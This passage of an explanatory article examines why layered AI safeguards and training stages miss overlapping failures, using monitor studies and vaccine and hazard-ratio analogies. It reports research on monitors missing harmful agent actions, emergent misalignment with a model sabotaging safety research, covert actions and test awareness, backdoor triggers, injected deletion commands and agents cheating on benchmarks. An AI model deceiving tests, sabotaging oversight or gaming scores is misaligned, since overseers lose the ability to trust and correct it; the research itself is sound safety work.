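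There is strong evidence that judges miss many of the same failures, but weaker evidence that rules and judges miss failures independently. The rules and Opus had only seven joint misses, so the 95% interval for their joint miss rate is wide, from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The upper end is nearly twice the rate expected if their misses were independent. Yang specified a test of independence before collecting the final set of Claude verdicts, and none of the four pairings of the rules with a judge passed it.

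Pooling the actions also hides some overlap. The actions come from three collections, and the rules did worst on the one where the Claude judges did unusually well. After Yang adjusts for differences between collections, the four odds ratios for joint misses by the rules and a judge range from 1.7 to 4.0, where 1 would mean no association. None is clearly different from 1, but all four point toward overlap. The AgentTrust team had also tuned or corrected the rules using the other two collections. On the collection it hadn't used, the rules missed 46 of 87 harmful actions.

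Yang also tested the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky code snippets collected by another team. The rules missed 77% of these and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, and the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49. A judge's misses again overlapped less with the rules' misses than with another judge's, but multiplying the miss rates would still have underestimated how often both missed the same snippet. Nobody in either test was adapting their actions to get past the gates, as an attacker would.

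### A better rule layer that added nothing

Yang then added a pack of extra rules for cloud systems to the rule layer. The layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, a relative drop of 20%, when requests for review were counted as misses. A developer choosing layers by their separate scores would have seen this as progress.

Yang measured what the pack added to a stack by taking each of the four possible groups of three judges and counting the harmful actions that all three missed but the rules caught. The total across the four groups, which counts some actions more than once, was 86 both with and without the pack. On the collection where nearly all the gains occurred, all four judges had already caught every action that the pack newly caught.

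By comparison, a fourth judge caught 22 of the actions that the other three had missed, even though its average miss rate was close to that of the rule pack. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions when used alone, but it caught nine of the actions the three judges had missed, which was more than the rule pack caught.

The pack caught actions that the old rules missed but the judges easily caught, so a larger share of what the improved rules still missed was also missed by the judges. On the same collection, the rules and GPT-5.5 fell from 1.96 to 1.71 multiplication-equivalent layers, although they jointly missed exactly the same actions as before. Lowering one safeguard's miss rate therefore doesn't guarantee a lower joint miss rate. This was a single pack that caught fewer than 20 additional actions, and other improvements may well add more.

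### Errors that language models share

In Yang's study, using judges from different companies did little to reduce the overlap. A judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek overlapped with the OpenAI and Anthropic judges about as much as the Anthropic judges did with each other. The DeepSeek judge and GPT-5.5 together scored 1.26 layers.

Studies of other tasks have found the same thing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. This measure includes only questions that both models got wrong, so it shows that models make similar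 mistakes but not how often they fail on the same question.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, directly measured how often more recent models fail on the same comparisons. Each model picked the better of two answers, and a wrong pick counted as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 comparisons. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, where they were right only 71% of the time, the correlation was 0.60. For five smaller models with openly available weights, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.29.

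Depletion of susceptibles could explain why the better judges share more of their errors. As models improve, they stop making mistakes on the easy comparisons, so their remaining errors are concentrated on the hard ones. But more capable models may also work in more similar ways. Hossain and colleagues tested whether training models as judges causes the overlap by giving three small models further training of this kind. The correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so this training alone doesn't seem to be the cause.

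Errors of the strongest models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small ones. Low correlation is a reason to add a small model, but the model's quality matters too. On the 400 comparisons, a majority vote of the three leading judges was right 93.3% of the time, while a vote of eleven judges, strong and weak together, was right 91.5% of the time. On the safety dataset, the larger group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Both results are for majority votes, so neither shows what a weak judge would add to a sequence of layers.

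*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how often nine models from seven families are all wrong on the same item. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings.

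The overlap may extend beyond language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and decision models, a cheaper kind of automated judge. Possible causes include similar training, overly literal reading, marking conventions the judges weren't told about, and disagreement among the people who supplied the correct answers, but the data couldn't separate these. If the supposedly correct answer is wrong or depends on an unstated convention, every judge will seem to make the same mistake, and a study will overstate how much their real misses overlap.

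### Seven safeguards around one model

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. They used 100 harmful requests, repeated each test three times, and counted each harmful answer as a failure.

For the six weaker safeguards, the correlation between failures under any two ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs on the model with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62. The safeguards did not fail independently, but no pair's correlation was distinguishable from that baseline.

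The model itself is a large part of the explanation. Without safeguards it gave harmful answers to 74% of the requests, and its refusals of the rest affected every test. With one of the six safeguards in place, the failure rate ranged from 65% to 75%. Multiplying all six rates gives 14%, but this counts the model's own refusals six times. Counting them once, and treating a safeguard that made no improvement as having no effect, gives about 62%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the six together, the failure rate was 57%, with an interval from 51% to 62%. The comparison is rough because the tests with and without safeguards were not equally thorough, but it gives no sign that the naive product is too optimistic once the model's refusals are counted only once. This is mainly because most of the six safeguards achieved so little that there was hardly any protection to lose through overlap.

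Alotaibi and Ahmed instead compare the whole stack's failure rate with the share of requests that produced a failure under every one of the six safeguards in separate tests. That share was 47%, which they treat as the prediction for the stack, but the measured rate was 57%. They attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards. However, variation between runs could also produce such a gap. With a failure rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two runs on the unprotected model would both produce a failure on only about 67% of requests, even though neither run involved a safeguard.

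The stack's handling of harmless requests is better evidence of interaction. All seven safeguards together refused 83 of 100, including 23 that no safeguard had refused when tested alone. Some safeguards must have changed what the others received or how the model responded, so the stack as a whole did not behave as it would under pure selection.

The strongest safeguard was hard to assess because it let through only 3% of requests in the main tests, which left too few failures to show whether they coincided with those of other safeguards. In a second set of tests, it let through 19%. Two other safeguards blocked none of 800 test prompts, and their results had a correlation of 1 with each other and with the results of the unprotected model. That correlation doesn't show whether the two safeguards share weaknesses, because the model answered every prompt as it would have without them.

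A repeat on Llama-2-7b-chat, another small model from 2023, was mostly inconclusive about the pairs. The unprotected model failed on only about 15% of requests, and the correlation between runs varied from 0.17 to 0.50. Both models are far less capable than current ones, and the study doesn't show that larger systems would behave the same way.

### Difficult cases or shared blind spots

Two checks might miss the same failure because it is hard for any check to catch, or because they share a blind spot, such as a turn of phrase that language models trained on similar text all misread. For a given pair of checks, the cause doesn't affect the joint miss rate, since the covariance is the same either way.

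Why the earlier layers missed the remaining failures affects how well the next layer will work. If those failures are hard in general, which is depletion of susceptibles in its simplest form, every later layer will catch a smaller share than its separate test predicts. If they are hard only for language models, another language model will do badly on them, but a rule or a human reviewer may still catch the share its separate test predicts.

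Researchers have tried to tell these apart by measuring how difficult each case is and checking how much of the overlap disappears among equally difficult cases. For each pair of judges, Yang measured an action's difficulty by how many of the other layers had missed it. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a request's difficulty by how often the unprotected model had failed on it. The table shows how much of the overlap each measure accounts for.

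| Study | Layers compared | Measure of difficulty | Share of overlap due to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | Pairs of judges | Misses by the other two judges | 54% or 62% |
| Yang | Pairs of judges | Misses by the other two judges and the rules | 32% or 48% |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Six safeguards on Vicuna-7B | Failures of the unprotected model | 71% |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | The same, in a second set of tests | Failures of the unprotected model | 48% |
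| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Six safeguards on Llama-2-7b-chat | Failures of the unprotected model | 34% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Leading language models | Errors by smaller models | None on one dataset, about 10% on the other |
| Kohli | Nine language models | Disagreement among people | 7%, or 13.5% with finer categories |

The studies in these rows measured overlap differently. Yang used joint misses above the naive product, and the paired figures come from the two ways of counting requests for review. Alotaibi and Ahmed, like Hossain and colleagues, used correlations, and Kohli used the shortfall in the accuracy of a majority vote. But Yang's figures range from 32% to 62% for the same judges and actions, so differences between studies can't fully explain the variation.

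Nobody observes difficulty directly. If the other layers used to measure it share the pair's blind spot, they will miss the same cases, and the analysis will count the blind spot as difficulty. Yang's first measure has this problem because it uses language models to decide what is hard for language models. Adding the rules makes the measure less dependent on language models but also noisier, because what the rules miss is a poor guide to what a judge would find hard. The noisier measure accounts for less of the overlap. The true share could lie outside the range.

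The other measures have similar weaknesses. The comparisons that are hard for smaller models may differ from those that are hard for the leading ones, which could be why adjusting for the smaller models' errors changed so little. People may disagree about an item for reasons that don't make it harder for a model. An unprotected model's failures show how readily it gives a harmful answer, not how hard the request is for a safeguard to recognise. Alotaibi and Ahmed also fitted a statistical model that infers each request's difficulty from all the tests at once, which raised the share on Vicuna-7B from 71% to 83%.

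Yang also tested whether the judges shared a difficulty in spotting disguised commands, such as encoded ones. If they did, harmful actions that disguised a command should have got past two judges at once more often than other harmful actions of similar difficulty, but they did so less often. This counts against that shared blind spot, though few disguised actions got past any two judges, and it doesn't rule out others.

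A developer can still choose the next layer without knowing why the earlier layers miss the same failures. Of the actions that three judges had missed in Yang's collections, the rules caught about four times as many as a fourth judge did, and that count doesn't depend on why the judges missed them. The cause matters when the developer wants to predict how an untried layer would perform on the remaining failures.

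## When training changes the failures it leaves behind

A monitor that only blocks or allows actions doesn't change the model, so a failure that gets past it is no harder or easier for the next monitor to catch. Alignment training does change the model, by adjusting its weights, the single set of internal numbers it uses to produce everything it writes. An adjustment meant to stop one kind of misbehaviour can therefore affect any other behaviour, including the failures that the training doesn't remove.

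### The assumptions behind pure selection

Pure selection assumes that every failure exists before the first layer acts, that how hard a failure is for a given layer to remove is fixed, whatever the other layers have done, and that layers can remove failures but can't add any.

These assumptions are reasonable for a simple monitor, or for an audit used only to decide whether to release a model. Training can make all three false. The model may start to give bad answers to prompts it used to handle well, and a problem that an audit would have found before training may become harder to find.

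The formula for two layers needs two changes to allow for this. Let A be a training stage, B a later layer, and N the number of original failures. Write θB′ for a failure's difficulty for B after A has changed the model, C for the number of new failures that A creates, and m for B's average miss rate on those new failures. The expected number of failures left after both layers is:

N × E[θA θB′] + C × m

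Under pure selection, θB′ equals θB and C is zero, which gives back the original formula.

In the earlier example, the first layer left 800 easy failures and 1,800 hard ones, and the second reduced the total to 1,700. Suppose the first layer is a training stage that also turns half of the surviving easy failures into hard ones. It still leaves 2,600 failures, so a developer who only counts survivors won't notice the change. But 2,200 of them are now hard, so the second layer leaves 2,020 instead of 1,700. If the training also creates 500 new hard failures, another 450 get past the second layer.

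### Four reasons why a failure can remain

Antibiotic treatment can fail in two similar ways. The drug may kill most of the bacteria and leave a few that were already resistant, which is selection. Or bacteria may become resistant during treatment, by mutating or by picking up a gene from other bacteria. Either way, a second course of the drug works badly, but a doctor could have found resistant bacteria before treatment only in the first case.

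For a failure that developers find after alignment training, there are four possible explanations.

| Explanation | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| It was resistant from the start | The failure exists, and later layers would mostly miss it | The same |
| Training made it resistant | The failure exists, and a later layer would often catch it | The failure exists, and that layer mostly misses it |
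| Training confined it | The misbehaviour appears in many situations | It appears only in situations that the training didn't cover |
| Training created it | The failure doesn't exist | The failure exists |

Whether confinement counts as selection depends on what counts as one failure. If the behaviour is a separate failure on each prompt, training has removed some failures and left the others alone, which is pure selection. If the behaviour is a single failure across all prompts, training has made it harder to find by limiting it to fewer prompts. This is induced resistance, in which one layer makes a remaining failure harder for later layers to find or remove.

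### Misbehaviour outside the situations covered by training

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study of a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training (reward hacking). The cheating led to emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad behaviour starts to behave badly in many unrelated ways. Owain Evans, who leads the research group Truthful AI, told Qureshi (2026) in an interview that the model tried to sabotage safety research when the researchers had it work on a real codebase.

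The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: misbehaviour fell to zero in tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. The 70% is the worst result among several tests, so the training had some effect on agentic tasks. This supports confinement, and nothing in the summary suggests that the training made agentic behaviour worse.

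Dubiński and colleagues, including Evans, looked for the same pattern after other remedies. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws, which makes it give malicious answers about other subjects too. They then trained it on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations and asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

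After 10,000 conversations, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) told it to format its answers as Python code, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. GPT-4o without any of this training gave none.

That is roughly ten answers out of 2,400, mostly on two of the eight questions, so the later training had removed nearly all the misbehaviour in the coding context too. Selection can explain the misaligned answers that remained. In the original work on emergent misalignment, prompts that resembled code had raised GPT-4o's misaligned answers from 20% to 65%. The coding context was therefore the worst one before the later training, which contained only ordinary conversations.

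Mixing good data with the bad from the start of training worked less well. When 20% of the training examples were flawed code and the rest were ordinary conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions but to 22.3% of questions with the coding prompt. With 90% flawed code, the rates were still below 0.4% on plain questions and 25.0% with the coding prompt. Even a large share of ordinary conversations barely reduced the misbehaviour in the coding context, but a developer who tested only plain questions would have thought the problem was solved.

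The cue can be much less obvious than a coding format. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip. In the interview, Evans gave the example of a model that suggested freelancing to someone who wanted to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry. A tester who doesn't know about the recipes has no reason to ask about the sea. Evans also doubted that activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity, could find such a trigger while it is inactive.

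Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI met a related difficulty in a study published in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Across 26 sets of tests unlike the training tasks, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose, fell from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers still found misbehaviour when they searched further. The model also often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer.

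Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to situations that look like tests. If so, the rate in ordinary use is higher than 0.4%, and a second round of similar tests won't reveal the difference. The study couldn't determine how much of the drop came from this awareness, so it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's result that the improvement is limited in this way.

### Evidence that training hardens or creates failures

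The best-known case of induced resistance comes from Sleeper Agents (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors that could survive safety training. Training against adversarial prompts could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then stopped misbehaving on prompts that merely resembled the trigger, so testers lost a clue that a backdoor existed. Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately, which is an obvious objection to the result, but the model trained on flawed code acquired a trigger that nobody had designed.

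A method meant to prevent bad behaviour can even create a trigger for it. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the bad training examples that asks for or excuses the bad behaviour, so that the model doesn't learn to behave that way in general. Dubiński and colleagues tested it on a dataset containing 90 harmless-looking answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. Models trained on this data without inoculation called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers when asked their name in that format.

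The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of them called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With it, the models that the researchers analysed further did so nearly every time. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behaviour in many cases. The remedy nearly removed the failure from one set of prompts but made it more common on another, which selection alone can't do.

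The size of this effect varied a lot. When prompted to be funny while roleplaying, some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. With a different inoculation instruction, the only triggers that remained were ones that closely resembled the instruction.

The form of training mattered too. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Anthropic uses inoculation prompting to train its Claude models, and its study reported that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. In Anthropic's training, the model learns from its own answers and the data includes written reasoning, so the side effect is probably smaller there. However, Dubiński and colleagues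 didn't test reinforcement learning, the kind of training Anthropic used.

Safety training can also leave a model worse than it was. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, cite an experiment on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The untrained model refused a hidden request to delete a user's account, but a version trained to resist such attacks carried out the deletion in 78% of attacks of this type. Li and Zhao attribute this to training that taught the model to react to suspicious wording, which these requests lacked. Theirs is a position paper that reports the experiment second-hand, but the result, if accurate, would be a clear case of training creating a failure.

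### What post-training did to different starting points

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They trained some on millions of synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, others on documents about AI systems behaving badly, and one on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. All the models then went through the same post-training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers tested the models on 2,671 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action.

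The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. "Late" means during midtraining, a stage near the end of pretraining, and "last" means in a short extra stage after that. The figures after post-training come from tests where the system prompt told the model that it is an AI assistant, because that prompt is closest to the wording of the earlier test.

| Added documents | When | Before post-training | After post-training |
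|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| None, with AI content filtered out | – | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| AI behaving badly | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| AI behaving badly | Late | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| AI behaving badly | Last | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| AI behaving well | Throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| AI behaving well | Late | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| AI behaving well | Last | 0.9% | 14.4% |

In the model with no added documents, post-training left about 92% of the misaligned choices in place. If post-training had the same miss rate in every model, the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI just before post-training would have ended up making misaligned choices about 0.8% of the time. The actual rate was 14.4%, so post-training must have created failures or brought back ones that the documents had removed. Tice and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the two stages, because their documents covered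 deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in post-training were mostly about users asking for harmful material.

The same calculation errs in the other direction for the model trained throughout on documents about badly behaved AI. It predicts about 47% misalignment, but this model ended at 26.8%, well below the model with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for post-training to target. A training stage can therefore make failures more susceptible to the next stage as well as more resistant. Post-training also removed a larger share of misaligned choices from the models that received the documents late or last than from the model with no added documents (about 30% and 35%, against 8%). But those two models started so much worse that they still ended up more misaligned than the model with no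 added documents.

These results come from single training runs, because each run is expensive, and choosing between two written options is a simple test. But the rise from 0.9% to 14.4% is too large to be explained by the wording of the prompts, which changed the results by only about one percentage point. All three models trained on documents about well-behaved AI also remained far better than the unmodified model, so adding the documents was worthwhile.

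Tice and colleagues then checked whether further training would undo the effects of post-training. They trained the models on 1.9 million more conversations, made up of multiple-choice questions and Python problems, with nothing about safety. Misalignment stayed near where post-training had left it. This counts against the idea that post-training merely hides failures, which return as soon as a developer trains the model on something else.

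By contrast, training on bad medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice made all four main models broadly misaligned, including the one trained on text about well-behaved AI throughout. Low misalignment after earlier layers didn't protect these models from new failures.

### Swapping the order of two stages

Under pure selection, swapping two layers does not change the final residual. If the residual changes by more than chance can explain, something other than selection is happening.

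The training stage that turns half of its easy survivors into hard failures shows how the test works. When this stage came first, 2,020 failures survived both layers. If it comes second, the other layer has already reduced the easy failures from 8,000 to 800, and 1,700 failures survive the training, of which 80 were easy and 1,620 were hard. The training makes some of those 80 harder, but this doesn't change the total because no layer follows.

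*OrthAlign* (2025) reports results for training on harmlessness and helpfulness in both orders, using a method designed to stop the two goals from interfering with each other. When helpfulness came last, the model gave harmless answers 88.1% of the time and scored 71.1% for helpfulness. With the order reversed, the figures were 92.7% and 61.9%. Harmful answers were therefore about 60% more common when helpfulness came last. The paper calls the method robust to order because the average of the two scores barely changed, but that average doesn't show the difference in harmful answers. Later training on one goal appears to have undone some of the training on the other.

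*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that safety gains in agents survived later training for helpfulness. Earlier studies, mostly of chat models that refuse harmful requests, had found that further training easily weakens safety, sometimes even when the new data is harmless.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that a model whose pretraining ended with safety text refused no more requests than other models after the first stage of post-training, but kept far more of its refusals through the next stage. This held for two training algorithms, but only when the safety text came last. Two models with the same test results at one stage could therefore differ at the next, and ordinary testing would miss this. The extra refusals were poorly targeted, since the model also refused more harmless requests that merely looked risky.

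*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that began a set of safety measures at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%. The measures included rewriting harmful text to explain its dangers and adding examples of refusals. Until the measures began, the models read only text that had passed a safety filter. When pretraining ended, the models that began the measures after 20% or 60% were safest with ordinary text generation, but starting immediately was best with a generation method that discards continuations likely to be harmful.

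Starting earlier also adds safety data, so order isn't the only thing that changes. But if the measures only removed failures, applying more of them shouldn't have left a less safe model. Neither starting point leaves fewer failures in every setting, because the result reverses between the two generation methods.

None of these experiments reverses the order of two stages meant to remove the same failures. Most show later training weakening or preserving the effects of earlier training, which is little evidence about whether failures that survived one safety stage became harder for the next to remove. To test that, researchers would need to train models on the same two safety datasets in both orders, several times each, and measure the remaining failures in situations the training covered and in situations it didn't. Finding the same failures after both orders wouldn't prove that the stages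 only removed the easier failures and left the rest unchanged, because each stage could make the surviving failures harder for the other to remove by the same amount.

### Failures that researchers can measure

A failure that remains after training may also just be one that nobody has worked on properly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods and tested them on small models, aiming to improve scores on three to five benchmarks without reducing general ability.

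For all ten problems, the best-scoring method also improved the result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced the target behaviour in almost all open-ended conversations with an automated auditor. In a separate experiment, the agents reduced all ten problems together in two larger models. One was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. At least some failures that ordinary training leaves behind are therefore not very resistant to methods aimed directly at them.

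The agents also did better than single proposals from 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs in which they caught the agents cheating, for example by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

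The agents' success depended on benchmarks that people had already built. When the agents had only one benchmark for a problem, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, much as safety training on chats left misbehaviour in agentic tasks. Using several benchmarks from different sources solved this for known problems. For a failure that nobody has described, there is no score to improve and no way to check whether a fix has generalised.

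Once testers find such a failure, they can build benchmarks for it, and it may then be easy to fix. Finding it is the hard part, especially when the trigger is as unexpected as a fishing trip. If developers get better at removing every failure they can measure, a growing share of the remaining failures will be ones they can't measure. This is another case of depletion of susceptibles, in which the susceptible failures are the ones that are easy to measure.

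### How far selection alone can explain the residual

Selection alone explains Anthropic's result if each prompt counts as a failure, because chat prompts were easy for the safety training to fix and agentic ones were hard. But even with the correct explanation, a developer will make a bad forecast if it tests the wrong prompts. Suppose 90% of the original failures occur in chats and 10% in agentic tasks, and training removes all of the first group and 30% of the second. The true miss rate is 7%. A test that uses only chats would measure it as zero, and multiplying zero by the miss rate of any later layer still gives zero. An audit that also relies on chats would seem to confirm that estimate while missing all of the remaining 7%.

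When training hardens or creates failures, testing each layer only on the original model isn't enough, even with the right prompts. In the study by Tice and colleagues, the same post-training removed nearly half of the misaligned choices in one model and increased them sixteenfold in another. A single miss rate for post-training can't describe both results. Adding a covariance measured on the original failures wouldn't fix this, because some of the final failures didn't exist yet when it was measured.

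## How a method's place in the sequence changes its measured effect

In the example with 8,000 easy failures and 2,000 hard ones, the three identical layers have different measured effects. The first removes 74.0% of the original failures, the second 9.0% and the third 2.3%. Swapping two of the layers would not change these figures, because whichever layer acts first removes 74.0%.

Measuring a layer only alone or only in third place can mislead a developer. Someone who tests it alone and then adds it in third place will expect it to remove 74% of the failures that reach it, but it will remove only 14% (234 of 1,700). Someone who has measured it only in third place may think it a weak method, although it would remove 74% of the failures if the other two layers were absent. Both measurements are correct, but only the one in third place shows what the layer adds to the two already there.

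Epidemiologists have studied the second mistake more closely, because it can make a vaccine or a drug look as if it has stopped working.

### Why a vaccine can seem to wane

Vaccine efficacy is the percentage by which vaccination reduces the incidence of a disease over some period. If 10% of an unvaccinated group and 7% of a vaccinated group fall ill over ten months, the efficacy is 30%. To find out whether protection wanes, researchers compare efficacy in an early period with efficacy in a later one. They usually exclude people who have already had the disease from the later calculation, which introduces selection bias.

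*Risk Heterogeneity and the Illusion of Waning Vaccine Efficacy* (Fay et al., 2022) gives an example with two kinds of people, one with four times the risk of the other. The vaccine cuts everybody's risk by about 75% throughout. In the early period, the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups have the same mix of people, and the measured efficacy is 75%. By the late period, many high-risk people in the unvaccinated group have caught the disease and left the comparison, while the vaccine has protected most of the high-risk people in the other group. The vaccinated group now has a larger share of high-risk people, so the measured efficacy falls to 62%, although nobody's protection has changed.

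Assigning people to groups at random doesn't prevent this, because it only makes the groups alike at the start. A larger trial doesn't prevent it either, because the same proportions would drop out.

In simulations reported in *Competing Heterogeneities in Vaccine Effectiveness Estimation*, a vaccine with a constant effect appeared to wane by different amounts in populations with the same average risk but different spreads of risk. The amount of apparent waning also depends on how many people catch the disease. Fay and colleagues expect little distortion in an early Covid vaccine trial where fewer than 0.5% of participants fell ill, because illness had removed hardly anyone from the comparison.

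Malaria is common enough for the problem to matter in practice. In a trial of the RTS,S vaccine in Mozambique, efficacy was 29.9% in the first six months, 16.8% in months 21 to 33 and 11.8% in months 33 to 45. *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response* concludes that the decline could be real waning or an artefact of uneven risk. A later pooled analysis, *Efficacy of RTS,S malaria vaccines*, found that uneven exposure could account for the apparent waning in data from a single transmission season. It found no clear bias of this kind in two clinical malaria datasets that included four years of monitoring, possibly because a person's exposure changes from year to year, so fewer people stay at low risk throughout.

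### How a hazard ratio drifts

Medical trials often report a hazard ratio, which is the rate of new events among treated people who haven't yet had one, divided by the same rate among untreated people. Hernán (2010), in *The Hazards of Hazard Ratios*, argued that selection is built into this measure. The ratio for each later year covers only people who are still free of the event, and the treatment has helped determine who they are.

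Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, work through an invented trial with 500 people in each group. Half of the people carry an undiscovered genetic factor that makes their death rate five times as high. The treatment halves the death rate of both carriers and non-carriers throughout the trial. After five units of time, 72 of the 267 survivors in the treated group are carriers (27%), compared with 21 of the 173 survivors in the control group (12%). By then the hazard ratio has risen from 0.50 to about 0.70, as if the treatment had lost part of its effect. Much later, when almost all the carriers in both groups have died, the ratio returns to 0.50.

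Post, van den Heuvel and Putter (2024), in *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models*, derive a general formula for this drift. Let U be the hazard that a person would have without treatment, and suppose that the treatment multiplies everybody's hazard by the same number r. The hazard ratio that researchers observe at time t is then:

r × E[U | treated, no event by t] / E[U | untreated, no event by t]

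In the genetic example, r is 0.5. The survivors at time five would have an average untreated death rate of 0.208 in the treated group and 0.148 in the control group, and 0.5 × 0.208/0.148 gives 0.70. The fraction is above one when a treatment is protective and below one when it is harmful, so in both cases the effect looks weaker than it is. A harmful treatment may even appear to protect people.

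Post and colleagues also point out that the event times can't show whether such drift comes from selection or from a real change in the effect, because different combinations of the two can produce the same data. Data on groups of related people, such as families, could in theory separate them.

A monitor for an AI system could seem to weaken in the same way. Suppose a developer runs two copies of a system, each with 500 failures, and repairs each failure the first time it does harm. Without a monitor, half of the failures would each do harm once every two months on average, and the other half once every ten months. One copy has a monitor that blocks half of all harmful actions at random. These are the rates in the genetic example, with months as the unit of time, so after five months the monitor would seem to prevent only 30% of the harm per remaining failure.

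The developer probably wouldn't know how many failures remained and would compare the numbers of new incidents instead. By then, the copy with the monitor would have about 28 incidents a month and the copy without it about 25, which would make the monitor look useless. Over the whole five months, however, the copy with the monitor would have had 233 incidents and the other 327.

Bartlett and colleagues recommend cumulative comparisons like this for trials, such as comparing the share of each original group that survives to a fixed date. They accept that a hazard ratio for a given time correctly describes how the event rate among survivors would differ if the whole population received one treatment rather than the other. Readers are mistaken when they take this ratio as the treatment's effect on an individual's risk.

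### The hormone-therapy trial

Hernán's main example was a randomised trial by Manson and colleagues, which compared combined hormone therapy with a placebo. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.24 overall, but it fell from 1.81 in the first year to 0.70 in years six to eight. Hernán argued that selection could produce this apparent change from harm to protection even if the therapy was harmful throughout, because the women most prone to heart disease would have developed it early, especially in the treated group.

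Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, tested whether selection could explain a drop of that size. They simulated trials with 16,600 women, 335 cases of heart disease and a constant true ratio of 1.81. In one set of 6,000 trials, some women had a hidden factor that multiplied their risk by 25, and the share of women with this factor varied between trials. Only one of these trials produced an overall ratio as low as 1.24, and none produced a ratio as low as 0.70 in the last period. With the most extreme continuous spread of risk they tried, the overall ratio was as low as 1.24 in 9.6% of trials, and the last-period ratio was as low as 0.70 in 0.5%.

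Selection can explain little of the fall in this trial, because only about 2% of the women developed heart disease, so most of the high-risk women were still in both groups at the end. Abrahamowicz and colleagues suggest that women stopping the treatment was a larger cause, since 42% of those assigned to it stopped. That can't be the whole explanation either, because the overall ratio among women who kept to their assigned treatment was 1.50, well below 1.81. Some of the fall may also be chance, as the 95% confidence interval for the ratio in the final period runs from 0.42 to 1.14.

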